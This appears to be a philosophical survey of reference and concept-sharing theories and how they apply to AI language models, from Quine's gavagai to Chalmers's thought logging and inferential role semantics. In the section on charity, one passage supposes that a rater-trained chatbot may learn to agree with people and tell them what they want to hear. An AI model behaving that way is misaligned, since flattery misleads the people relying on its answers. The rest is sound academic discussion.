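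A second translator suspects that these people don't think in terms of whole objects, so he writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Every test that supports "rabbit" supports his translation equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. He could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But he would first have to translate "the same as", and if he chooses "part of the same animal as", the man's answer will fit his translation too.

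Quine concluded that there is no fact, not even a hidden one, about which translation is right, a thesis he called the inscrutability of reference. He thought this was also true of neighbours who speak the same language, so on his view a dermatologist and a patient don't determinately refer to the same thing either.

Someone who rejects Quine's behaviourism can appeal to causes and functions as well as behaviour. But these don't obviously help settle what "gavagai" refers to, since anyone in causal contact with a rabbit is also in contact with its parts, just as Ostertag's chemists were in contact with oxygen whenever they handled water.

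### The permutation argument

A more general argument shows that an interpreter can change what every word refers to at once without changing which sentences are true. The new referents can have nothing to do with the old ones, whereas rabbit parts are at least close to rabbits.

Suppose a language is used to talk about three objects, a, b and c. The name "n" refers to a, the name "m" refers to c, and the predicate "F" applies to a and b. If we replace a with b, b with c, and c with a throughout, then "n" refers to b, "m" refers to a, and "F" applies to b and c.

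| Sentence | Original assignment | Permuted assignment | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| n is F | a is one of a and b | b is one of b and c | true |
| m is F | c is not one of a and b | a is not one of b and c | false |
| Exactly two things are F | a and b | b and c | true |

This works for every sentence in the language, because an object falls under "F" on the original assignment exactly when its replacement falls under "F" on the new one. The same is true of words for relations if the interpreter replaces both objects in each pair. So someone who knew only which sentences were true could not tell the assignments apart.

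Chalmers describes the same problem for thoughts in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*. Interpretivists usually say that people have whichever beliefs and desires would make their actions rational. But once we have one interpretation that does this, we can easily permute the contents of the beliefs and desires together to get others that do it equally well.

The natural reply is that "rash" has a causal connection to rashes and none to their replacements. Putnam, who used arguments of this kind himself, answered that the words in a sentence about causal connections can be permuted too. Most externalists object that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone has a sentence about it. They seem right, but then truth and rationality don't fix reference on their own, and the interpretivist has borrowed the causal connection from a rival theory.

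Robbie Williams, whose book Chalmers is discussing, openly borrows Neander's theory of function to settle the contents of perception and action, and leaves the rest to interpretation. Williams thinks this isn't enough, because perception and action reach only a limited "bubble" around the thinker, and an interpretation could permute the referents outside it. Chalmers disagrees. Suppose someone can perceive things only within 100 metres. If perception gives her a concept of being one metre apart, she can use it repeatedly to think about objects 200 metres away, and her thoughts will have definite content.

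A medical model with a camera might start referring to skin in this way. A text-only chatbot has no such contact with skin, so it would need to inherit the reference of human words or satisfy some further constraint.

### Charity and humanity

Davidson, who invented Swampman, gave Quine's translator a principle to follow. What the man says depends both on what his words mean and on what he believes. If the translator knew either, she could work out the other, but she begins with neither. Under Davidson's principle of charity, she assumes that most of the man's beliefs are true by her own standards, and assigns meanings to his words accordingly. Davidson thought that beliefs come in large coherent patterns, and that anyone she can interpret must therefore share many of hers. He went on to doubt that there could be a conceptual scheme nobody could translate.

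Charity excludes interpretations on which a speaker is wrong about nearly everything, but it can't exclude permutations, which make exactly the same sentences true. It can also mislead an interpreter whose senses differ from the speaker's. Imagine a machine that detects heat and produces the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is near. The interpreter, who sees rabbits, takes it to have true beliefs about rabbits. If it then says "gavagai" of a warm loaf of bread, charity gives her a reason to look for a reading on which it was right, such as "small warm thing". She can find that reading only because she has a concept of warmth. If the machine detected something she had no concept of, the most charitable interpretation she could think of might still be wrong.

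Errors cause the opposite difficulty. When Butlin's imaginary chatbot called a marker-pen mark a tattoo, it seemed to be wrong about tattoos. But an interpreter determined to be charitable could take its "tattoo" to mean any mark on the skin, and then the chatbot would have made no mistake.

Interpreters who apply the principle of charity also assume that speakers mostly say what they believe. But the raters who help train a chatbot may reward it for agreeing with them. An interpreter who took its agreement as sincere would conclude that the chatbot shared her beliefs, when it might only have learned to tell people like her what they want to hear.

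In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. The interpreter should prefer a reading on which the connections between a speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings are as similar as possible to her own. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man Paul can see is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter following the principle of charity would have reason to credit Paul with a true belief about the man in the garden. Grandy thought it more sensible to credit him with a false belief about the man in front of him, because anyone in Paul's position would make that mistake.

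The principle of humanity handles human error better than the principle of charity does, but it requires the interpreter to imagine herself in the speaker's position. Nobody knows what she would believe about rashes if she had read millions of sentences about them but never seen skin. The principle might also lead her to favour a humanlike explanation for an error that a person would never make.

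Perhaps an interpretable machine needs only logic and some match between its goals and its actions, and doesn't have to resemble people in other ways. Chalmers observes that we can easily imagine and interpret people who are completely amoral, and with slightly more trouble people who never learn from experience. We find it much harder to imagine someone who can't draw the simplest logical conclusions, or whose actions bear no relation to what she wants. This weaker requirement would let us interpret very strange machines, but it would also leave us with fewer constraints for choosing between interpretations.

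### Maximising knowledge

The philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested that the best interpretation is the one on which a speaker knows the most, rather than the one on which most of her beliefs are true. Cappelen and Dever use an example to contrast the two principles. Alex looks at Bea and forms many hasty beliefs about her, nearly all of them false. By coincidence, they are all true of Ceres, whom Alex has never met or heard of. If the best interpretation maximises truth, Alex's thoughts are about Ceres. Williamson's principle implies that they are about Bea, because Alex knows a few things about her, such as that she is in front of him, but can't know anything about Ceres, since any true belief about her would be a lucky accident.

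The principle also counts against permuted interpretations. Assigning "Bea" to a distant rock might keep all of Alex's sentences true, but he has no way of knowing about the rock. A machine's words would likewise refer to things it can know about, through whatever channels it has. A heat detector's "gavagai" would refer to something it can learn about through heat, and a text-only model might know about rashes from what people have written.

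This helps only if we can independently tell what a machine knows. Al-Khalfa, assessing the principle in *Ergo*, takes the contents of a speaker's beliefs as given and largely leaves aside what constitutes knowledge and how a physical system comes to have any. That is reasonable for English speakers. But people who deny that a language model refers to rashes will usually also deny that it knows anything about them, so the principle can't settle whether it refers to them.

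### Green and grue

David Lewis's constraint concerns the world rather than the speaker. He held that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. On his view, an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it assigns more natural properties.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had invented a property, grue, that shows why this might be necessary. Eklund's *AI and Alien Languages* defines something as grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so all past uses of the word "green" fit the hypothesis that it means grue. Charity can't exclude that hypothesis, since speakers would have been right just as often if they had meant grue. Lewis can exclude it because grue things have little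 in common. Most permuted assignments fail for the same reason. If "rash" applied to whatever the permutation put in place of each rash, it would apply to a jumble of unrelated objects.

Goodman pointed out that "grue" looks artificial only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue and observed before *t*, or green and not. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not", and "green" would look just as artificial to them. Lewis's answer requires naturalness to be a fact about the world that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, which is a substantial metaphysical assumption.

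If it is such a fact, it offers an attractive explanation of how very different thinkers can refer to the same thing. A creature that smells water and a machine that measures its conductivity might both refer to H2O because H2O is the most natural kind that roughly fits how each uses its representation. But this explanation works only if both track the same natural property. A camera may track redness in skin while a thermal sensor tracks heat, and these properties may be equally natural and usually occur together in an inflamed patch. Naturalness gives no reason to think that the camera's and the sensor's states refer to the same thing.

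It is also unclear whether "rash" stands for a very natural property. Rashes have many different causes, and people group them together largely because of how they look and feel. A machine with no interest in how they look and feel might group skin conditions by cause. A strong preference for natural properties would then fit the machine's concepts better than the patient's.

Lewis's constraint could also hide a real difference. Eklund thinks it fairly obvious that there could be languages with predicates like "grue", including some so odd that people would struggle to learn them. Suppose someone changes a camera's filter at time *t*, so that blue things now produce the pixel values that green things used to produce. A unit that responds to those values responds to green things before *t* and to blue things afterwards. If the change was an accident, we can sensibly say that the unit stands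 for green and has started making mistakes. But if the makers trained the network on images from both before and after *t* because they wanted that grouping, we would be wrong to insist that the unit stands for green just because green is the more natural property.

### Removing the human parts of a theory

These constraints, like Kripke's baptisms, all came from thinking about human speakers. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *Making AI Intelligible*, first published in 2021, that existing theories of reference are anthropocentric, meaning that they mix what matters for reference with features peculiar to people. Before applying a theory to a machine, they say, we should identify the general role each human feature plays and ask what might play that role in the machine.

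Their main example is SmartCredit, a neural network that assesses borrowers and classifies an applicant called Lucie as "high risk". Unlike the person who named gold in Kripke's account, SmartCredit perceives no samples and may have no intentions. But perhaps perception and intention are only the way humans connect a word to samples, and training on the records of past borrowers connects SmartCredit's "high risk" to its samples.

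Some of those records may be mislabeled, but this needn't matter, just as Kripke's pile of nuggets could include some fool's gold. Cappelen and Dever also consider a possible confusion with bitcoin speculators. Suppose nearly everyone the records label "high risk" had speculated in bitcoin. The training then seems to anchor "high risk" to bitcoin speculation as firmly as to the chance of default, and it could matter a great deal to Lucie which one SmartCredit's output is about. An abstracted theory has to choose between them, as a functional theory did with the cow and the grass.

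To choose between such theories, they use Williamson's principle, which they take to mean that the correct theory of reference for a system is the one that maximises knowledge. They also consider a version that counts the interpreter's knowledge instead of the system's. On that version, SmartCredit's "high risk" would mean whatever allowed the bank to learn the most from it, whether or not SmartCredit itself knew anything. But this makes shared reference suspiciously easy. If a machine had found a useful distinction that nobody had thought of, people might learn more in practice by treating its output as about one of their own categories, and on this version the output would then really be about that category.

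In a review also titled *Making AI Intelligible*, Mahant identifies the book's premise that the outputs of AI systems seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. A sceptic can accept this appearance but deny that the outputs actually have those contents. Eklund similarly points out that a machine's outputs may seem to have content because it is convenient to speak as though they did.

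Eklund also criticises the theory's structure. If one theory says what fixes reference for humans and another says what fixes it for SmartCredit, something must explain why each theory applies where it does, and that explanation needs explaining in turn. Cappelen and Dever accept an endless series of such questions. Eklund doubts that there is an endless series of facts to answer them, and thinks that maximising knowledge could just be a general theory of reference from which the narrower ones follow. He adds that philosophers didn't need machines to see that a theory might be too human. Swampman was already a problem for theories that depend on evolutionary history, and he is easier to credit with thoughts than a machine is. These criticisms show that abstraction would produce an ordinary general theory, not that it is a bad method.

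Cappelen and Dever (2024) went further in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, which treats their earlier abstraction as only one possible response to the problem. They allow that what fixes content in a machine may be unlike what fixes it in people, and that the content itself may be alien. A model such as GPT-3 might, for example, express constraints on probabilities instead of anything true or false. An interpreter could not then apply the principle of charity, because applying it means interpreting sentences so that they come out true.

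### A log of a machine's thoughts

The philosophers who proposed these constraints could only imagine having complete information about a speaker. Lewis described an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. With a neural network, the interpreter's task is closer to a practical problem, because researchers can record every parameter and activation.

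Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that interpretability researchers try to recover a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Finding its concepts wouldn't be enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a network, it might be representing that one should kill humans or that one shouldn't. Identifying the complete proposition wouldn't be enough either, because the network could take it to be true, aim at it or merely suppose it.

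The aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A chess program's log might record that the program has the goal of winning, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and therefore has the goal of making that move. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers includes "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

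No current method comes close to producing such a log. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests it had a new belief. But when researchers gave such a model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Feng and colleagues used separate probes to find names and countries in a network's activations, and another probe to match them. This let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method is closer to producing a log, but it covers only the kinds of proposition that the researchers chose in advance.

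Externalism complicates the project because it makes reference depend partly on a system's environment. Chalmers suggests either adding facts about that environment to the interpreter's information or recording only "narrow" content, which depends on the system's internal states alone. A log of narrow content might contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Such a log may be enough to predict what a system will do, but networks on Earth and Twin Earth could have identical narrow logs while referring to different liquids.

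*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises Quine's problem again. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit a system equally well, there is no unique log to recover, and its contents will depend on the choices of whoever made it. The abstract concludes that we must either find much stricter constraints or give up interpretivism. Chalmers has some room to reply, because he doesn't rely on interpretation alone. He expects a successful theory to combine the information a state carries with how the system uses it. He also says language models arguably inherit meanings from natural language, which would give a text-only model a starting point that doesn't depend on perception.

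Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the methods. A researcher who trains a probe may find a pattern in the activations that separates true sentences from false ones. But most of the same sentences are both true and widely believed by experts, so the pattern might represent either property. Calling it "truth" may only reflect what the researcher was looking for.

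Friedman and Duede also doubt that a probe can distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. A dermatologist may treat a rash as infectious until the test results arrive without believing that it is. Belief should respond to evidence and not to the stakes, whereas acceptance can vary with the stakes. They therefore want researchers to combine internal measurements with tests of how a system behaves in many situations. Such tests could provide good evidence about whether a chatbot believes that a rash is infectious or only acts as if it were. They would be less useful for settling what its word "rash" refers to, since Quine's translator could ask about rabbits in as many situations as she liked and still not rule out that the word she was translating referred to undetached rabbit parts.

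## Sameness of concept as sameness of inferential role

"Shingles" and "herpes zoster" are names for one disease, so whatever determines what one name refers to also determines what the other refers to. But knowing what determines their reference doesn't explain how a patient can have two concepts of the disease, or what a dermatologist or a chatbot would need to share either concept. An explanation might start with how the patient uses each one. If she thinks she has shingles, she expects weeks of pain and rings her sister, who had it last year. If she reads in a letter that she has herpes zoster, she may think of cold sores and hide the letter.

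According to inferential role semantics, a difference of this kind makes them two concepts. A concept's identity depends on the inferences that lead into and out of the thoughts containing it, so two thinkers share a concept if it has the same inferential role in both.

### What belongs to a role

This idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's proposal that a word's meaning is its use. The philosopher Gilbert Harman revived it, and Ned Block became one of its main defenders. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) uses the broader term "conceptual role", which covers perception and decisions as well as inference. A thought's role includes both what it actually leads to and what it would lead to in situations that never arise.

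The word "and" is the easiest case. Someone who has the concept infers "it is red and it itches" from "it is red" and "it itches", and can infer either of the shorter sentences from the longer one. Having the concept takes hardly anything else. Other concepts come in groups. Physics students learn "force" and "mass" together, by solving problems with them, because neither can be defined without using other terms from the same family.

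Only some of a thought's causes and effects belong to its inferential role. *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (Block, 1986) compares thoughts to herring, whose culinary role includes what affects someone's dinner but not the herring's effects on penguins. Similarly, a cheerful thought may benefit the thinker's immune system, but that effect isn't part of the thought's meaning.

The theory gives a direct answer to Frege's puzzle. A student who knows that Cicero was an orator, but not that Cicero was Tully, can't use what she knows to answer an exam question about Tully. Her concepts of Cicero and Tully have the same referent but different inferential roles. Unlike the description theory, the theory doesn't require her to know anything that singles Cicero out.

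Inferential roles also include mistakes, which makes them hard to recognise as mistakes. Kripke considered someone who answers "5" when asked to add 68 and 57. This person may have got the sum wrong, or may use "plus" for a function that matches addition for smaller numbers and otherwise gives 5. Either way, the disposition to answer "5" is part of the role, so the role alone can't show that the answer is a mistake. To identify mistakes, some philosophers appeal to the person's dispositions to correct himself. Others appeal to an idealised role that leaves errors out, as physicists leave friction out of the laws of free fall. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot repeats a common misconception about eczema.

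### The slide into holism

For Block, the crucial question is when two inferential roles count as the same. Suppose one person infers "it is dangerous" from "it is a tiger" and another, who has only seen sleepy tigers in zoos, does not. Most people would say these two disagree about tigers but share the concept. If the second person also refused to infer "it is an animal", we would begin to doubt that they share it. A defender of the theory needs a reason to treat the two inferences differently.

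The traditional reason is that "tigers are animals" is analytic, or true by virtue of meaning alone, whereas "tigers are dangerous" is a discovery about tigers. Quine argued that no such distinction is scientifically respectable. Putnam's robot cats support Quine's view, since Putnam thought people would give up even "cats are animals" if they discovered that cats were robots.

Without a principled way to separate the inferences that determine a concept from those that don't, it seems that every inference counts or none does. If every inference counts, the patient gets a new concept of a rash whenever she hears about a new cream, and she has never had the same concept as her dermatologist. Two copies of one chatbot would also stop sharing a concept of a rash as soon as two patients told them different things about rashes.

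Without relying on analytic truths, some defenders look for a constitutive core, a small set of inferences that make the concept what it is. Christopher Peacocke proposes the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without further reason. Paul Horwich proposes the few regularities in someone's use of a word that explain all the others. Both proposals work well for "and" but are harder to apply to "cat". Block points out that if we keep only the inferences that look analytic and drop ones such as "it can probably purr", the remaining role fits "dog" equally well.

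Horwich's proposal would helpfully let us discover the core by studying how someone uses the word. But the core might vary between kinds of thinker. A dermatologist's use of "rash" may depend mainly on what he sees, which can't be true of a text-only chatbot. In that case, a core would keep a person's concept stable while her beliefs changed, but people and machines would still have different concepts.

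### Two factors, or no inferences at all

Twin Earth is a problem for any theory that locates roles entirely inside the thinker, because Oscar and his counterpart have "water" concepts with the same internal role that refer to different liquids. Block therefore prefers a two-factor theory, in which a concept has an internal role and a separate external factor, its referent, which something like a causal chain can fix. On this theory, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" differ only in the internal factor, while "Water is wet" as said on Earth and on Twin Earth differs only in the external one.

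Fodor and his collaborator Ernie Lepore asked what connects the two factors. Nothing in the theory seems to prevent a sentence from having the inferential role of "water is greenish" while being true only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they think the two make up meaning. His reply is fair but doesn't answer the question.

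Fodor also objected that inferential roles can't explain how he and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood, could mean the same thing by "water tastes great". Her thoughts lacked the links to sights and sounds that his had. A two-factor theorist can answer that their concepts of water had the same referent. This answer is plausible, but it relies entirely on the external factor. It explains how two very different thinkers can refer to the same thing, but the internal factor is still as holistic as before.

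Harman avoids having two factors by letting roles extend into the world, so that seeing water and drinking it are part of the role. These "long-arm" roles, as Block calls them, allow Oscar's concept to differ from his counterpart's. But they also make sensory differences matter more, since a text-only chatbot's role for "rash" includes no perceptual contact with skin.

Fodor's own solution was to deny that a concept's identity depends on inferences at all. Stainton and Viger (2000), reviewing his book *Concepts*, explain that on his atomist theory nobody needs one concept to have another. A thinker could have the concept of a rash without the concept of skin. She needs an informational link to rashes and something in her head that distinguishes this concept from any others she has of the same thing. Her beliefs can then change without changing the concept.

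Atomism has trouble explaining how people acquire concepts. If having the concept of a doorknob doesn't depend on knowing anything about doorknobs, it is hard to see why people typically acquire it from encountering doorknobs and not, to use Stainton and Viger's example, kosher dill pickles. This pattern would be easier to explain if people acquired the concept by learning what doorknobs are like and what they are for.

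Atomism is also of limited help in comparing different thinkers' concepts. For Fodor, the patient's concepts of shingles and herpes zoster differ because they involve different mental symbols. Identifying these symbols by their causal roles threatens to bring back holism. If we identify them by their form instead, we may have no way to compare a symbol in a dermatologist's brain with a list of numbers in a network. The two can still have the same referent, but then sharing a concept means little more than referring to the same thing.

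### Counting shared beliefs

The popular response to holism is to accept it and say that concepts need only be similar. Block suggested in 1986 that a science of the mind should replace the choice between "same meaning" and "different meaning" with similarity along many dimensions. Decision theorists had similarly replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. Clark and Prinz likewise use bad backs and chiropractors to argue that people's concepts need only be similar for psychology to generalise over them.

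This requires some way to measure how similar two concepts are. The simplest measure is the proportion of beliefs that two people share. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the patient and the dermatologist both hold these four beliefs about rashes:

- They are on the skin.
- They are typically red, raised and itchy.
- Some of them are infectious.
- Most of them clear up.

The patient also believes that heat, wool and worry bring them on, and the dermatologist believes that some of them are reactions to medicines. Between them they have six beliefs and share four, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. But "typically red, raised and itchy" could just as well count as three beliefs, in which case they share six out of eight and the overlap is 0.75, even though neither person's beliefs have changed.

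| How we count | Shared | Total | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| "Red, raised and itchy" as three beliefs | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| "Heat, wool and worry" as three beliefs | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

Weighting the beliefs would help a little. If each part of a divided belief gets a third of the original weight, the overlap stays at 0.67. But this assumes that the original list had the right units and that every item on it mattered equally. Somebody has to decide whether being on the skin matters more to the concept of a rash than clearing up does. This is the old question of which inferences belong to the concept, except that it now asks how much each one matters.

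The count also assumes that the beliefs in the "shared" column are the same. To say that both people believe rashes are on the skin, we must already know that their concepts of skin are the same, or at least similar enough. If we measure that by counting shared beliefs about skin, the same problem arises for those beliefs. With a language model, it isn't even obvious which beliefs to list, since the model may accept a sentence but reject a paraphrase of it.

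### Four jobs for identity

Even a good measure of similarity might not be much use. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), a paper directed at the philosopher Paul Churchland, Fodor and Lepore argue that a theory of meaning should do four things, and that similarity can't do any of them.

A theory should specify when sentences are true. "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" instead expressed a range of properties similar to being dead, that range would presumably include being comatose on one's deathbed, so the sentence could be true of a comatose Nixon, who would not be dead. Requiring only rough truth doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

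A two-factor theorist can reply that similarity applies only to the internal factor, while causal history gives "is dead" exactly one referent for everybody. Fodor and Lepore assume in a footnote that the ordinary notion of sameness of extension will survive. The objection therefore defeats a theory that replaces reference with similarity, but not one that keeps both.

Theories of meaning should also explain compositionality, the way the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts. "Brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat". Similarity of meaning doesn't carry over in this way. In Fodor and Lepore's example, "cat" is close in meaning to "leopard" in a sentence about a leopard on a mat, since both animals are felines. "Leopard" is in turn close to "explosion" in a sentence about a damaging explosion, since both can hurt people. But nothing in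 the sentence about the explosion is close in meaning to "cat".

This seems to misplace the need for similarity. A thinker composes thoughts from her own concepts, and her concept of brown can be exactly the same in both thoughts. Similarity matters only when someone compares her concepts with another person's.

Holists face the further problem that the role of a phrase may not follow from the roles of its words. Someone might infer "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" without inferring it from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake". Block answers that a holist can count everything a person infers from "rattling snake" as part of the role of "snake". Compositionality then holds trivially, as he admits, so it no longer explains how people understand phrases that are new to them.

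Fodor and Lepore argue that a finite set of translation rules can cover infinitely many sentences only by starting from words and building up. They add, correctly, that if the words match only approximately, nothing guarantees that the sentences will match even approximately. Suppose a foreign word covers both rashes and bruises, and a translator renders it as "rash". If a patient has a bruise but no rash, the foreign sentence denying that she has either is false, but its translation, "she has no rash", is true. A defender of similarity can only reply that translators accept this risk and add a few words when it matters.

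It remains to explain what people do. If someone wants something and believes that only a certain action will bring it about, she will normally try to perform that action. This holds only if the belief is about the same thing she wants. Wanting a diamond does not make someone want an imitation, even though the two are very similar. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may also look much like one without, because tigers hunt by staying hard to see.

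Here too, the desire and the belief normally belong to one person, so they can share the very same concept. Similarity is needed only for generalising across people. But Fodor and Lepore's underlying point still holds. Unlike identity, similarity is always in some respect, and you can't tell which respect matters, or whether two concepts are similar enough, without knowing the purpose. A chatbot's concept of a rash might be similar enough to the dermatologist's for warning people to keep away from newborns but not for choosing a steroid cream.

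These replies depend on a person's concept staying the same over time. A holist can't explain that by matching inferential roles, because the patient's beliefs, and so the concept's role, may change between her forming a desire and acting on it.

### Connection instead of matching

Perhaps two thoughts can contain the same concept because of how they are connected, even if their contents don't match. *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2016) contrasts two kinds of theory. On matching models, whether two thinkers share a concept depends on whether they fix its reference in the same way. On binding models, it depends on whether the right causal history links their tokens (particular occurrences of a concept in thought), much as relatives belong to one family because of descent, whether or not they look alike.

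The model starts from how thinking seems to the thinker. While someone is thinking about Hesperus, she doesn't wonder whether the Hesperus of one thought is the Hesperus of the next, and no astronomical evidence could make her surer that it is. The Schroeters call this guaranteed sameness *de jure*, and attribute it to mechanisms below consciousness that keep thoughts about one topic together. They think some such mechanism must exist because, if linking two thoughts always took a further judgement that they were about the same thing, linking that judgement to them would take another, and so on without end.

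They think memory and conversation extend these links. When the doctor tells Burge's patient that arthritis affects only the joints, the patient immediately takes this to be about the disease he is worried about. He doesn't compare definitions first, and if he did, they wouldn't match. The links between people make up a shared tradition, and by default every token in it refers to whatever the tradition as a whole refers to. The default can fail, as when "Madagascar" came to refer to the island instead of the mainland.

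Putnam shares the botanists' concept of an elm on the binding model, but not on a matching model. Deferring to experts makes a match harder, because he and a neighbour would share a deferential concept only if they would trust the same people in every imaginable community, which few neighbours would. The binding model also has a drawback, since it implies that we share no concepts with Swampman or with anyone on Twin Earth. The Schroeters accept this, arguing that any systematic theory will contradict some of what people ordinarily say about sharing concepts.

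Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, in *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements*, apply a similar idea to law. Lawyers can argue for years about what defamation is and still be discussing one topic, because their thoughts and remarks are related in the right way. On this account, their topic depends on what would best serve the main purposes of the practice.

The British philosopher Kit Fine defended a related view in *Semantic Relationalism* (2007), where he called the relation coordination. In "Cicero is Cicero", it is part of the meaning that both occurrences of the name stand for the same man. The two names in "Cicero is Tully" also stand for the same man, but their meanings don't require it. For Fine, this difference comes from how the names in each sentence are related, so "Cicero" and "Tully" need not differ in meaning when taken separately.

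Coordination offers a reply to the argument about the patient with two concepts of shingles and the dermatologist with one. The dermatologist's concept can be connected to the patient's "shingles" concept when she describes her symptoms and to her "herpes zoster" concept when he writes her a letter, while her two concepts remain unconnected to each other. But identity is transitive, so if his concept were identical to both of hers, hers would be identical to each other. Schroeter and Schroeter list this as an unsolved problem for binding models and mention that Fine and others have argued that relational accounts violate transitivity. Saying that connection is not strictly identity avoids the contradiction, but then "the same concept" has a looser meaning than it seemed to.

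### Could a person and a model be connected?

When a chatbot asks a patient about her rash, she takes the question to be about her rash, without wondering whether the chatbot means something else by the word. She therefore seems to connect the chatbot's use of the word with her own. Her message causes the activations that lead to the chatbot's reply, and training links the chatbot's use of "rash" to that of the people who wrote its training text. A researcher could check whether the chatbot applies what it learned from medical texts directly to her message, or first needs an extra step to establish that she and the texts mean the same thing by "rash".

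Binding is hard to apply to chatbots because it connects elements of thought, and the Schroeters describe the sameness as something that appears to a conscious subject. If a chatbot has no thoughts, a patient is connected to it only as she is to a leaflet, which she would also take to be about her rash. To include machines, one could keep the mechanism that links tokens and drop the conscious appearance it produces in people. That would extend the Schroeters' model, and it would still require an argument that the chatbot's internal states are concepts.

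This view makes it easier than the inferential-role view does for a chatbot trained on human text to share a human concept, because sharing the concept doesn't depend on how many beliefs the chatbot shares with the patient. But it makes sharing harder for a machine that learned alone. Suppose a network sorted unlabelled photographs of skin into groups, and one group contained exactly the photographs of rashes. The network would not share anyone's concept of a rash until someone connected its groups to human thought or talk.

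### Moral Twin Earth

Most philosophers judge that Oscar and his counterpart are talking about different things when they say "water". A moral version of Twin Earth seems to produce the opposite judgement.

Some moral realists, such as Richard Boyd, think that moral words refer in much the same way as "water". In the simple version of the theory given in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post, "right" refers to whichever natural property causally regulates people's praise and blame. If that property is maximising happiness, "right" refers to maximising happiness. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons ask us to imagine a planet where people use "right" just as we do, to praise, blame and decide how to act, but a different property regulates their use, such as conformity to certain duties whatever the consequences.

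If the causal theory is correct, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets. Suppose a visitor from Earth thinks it right to break a promise to spare ten people pain, and her host thinks it isn't. They would not be contradicting each other, any more than Oscar and his counterpart would if they argued about "water". But Levy explains in *Moore on Twin Earth* that Horgan and Timmons find it intuitive that the two peoples do disagree. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons conclude that a moral realist who adopts this kind of semantics ends up a relativist.

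*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes two standard realist defences. One is to explain away the intuition. Jorn Sonderholm tried this in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons defended the intuition against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The other is to find an account of moral language that avoids the problem, such as one on which the visitor and her host can mean different things by "right" and still disagree about what to do.

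Whoever is correct about ethics, the case shows that sameness of role and sameness of referent can support different judgements about whether a concept is shared. With "water", people care about what the liquid is, while with "right" they care about what the word commits them to doing. In a clinic, "urgent" may be closer to "right". If one triage system labels patients "urgent" by their risk of death and another by how much pain they are in, but staff see "urgent" patients first in both cases, a nurse would probably say that the systems disagree about who is urgent, not that they use the word for different things.

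The example also poses a difficulty for the binding model, since nothing had connected the two planets before the visit. The Schroeters could reply that ordinary judgements about shared meaning depend on many things besides sameness of concept.

### Meaning without reference

If a concept's identity depends on its relations to other concepts, a language model might learn much of the concept from text. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus in their thought experiment didn't know what "coconut" meant because it couldn't connect the word to coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such accordions exist. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, because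 they know that people pay for stamps and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

On this view, a model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "letter", "payment" and "delivery" has already acquired important parts of the concept of a stamp. Text can teach it these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite a 1980 result showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one.

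Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have exactly our concepts. They say that reference is an optional part of a concept's role, and that the octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", including what coconuts look like. People who didn't know that water was H2O also lacked part of a role, but "water" still had meaning for them. Piantadosi and Hill add that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or training objective. Butlin would disagree, since he thought that what training shaped a system to do was essential.

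The argument remains influential, and van Duijn and colleagues include it among three main replies to sceptics. They also mention a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers working on language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

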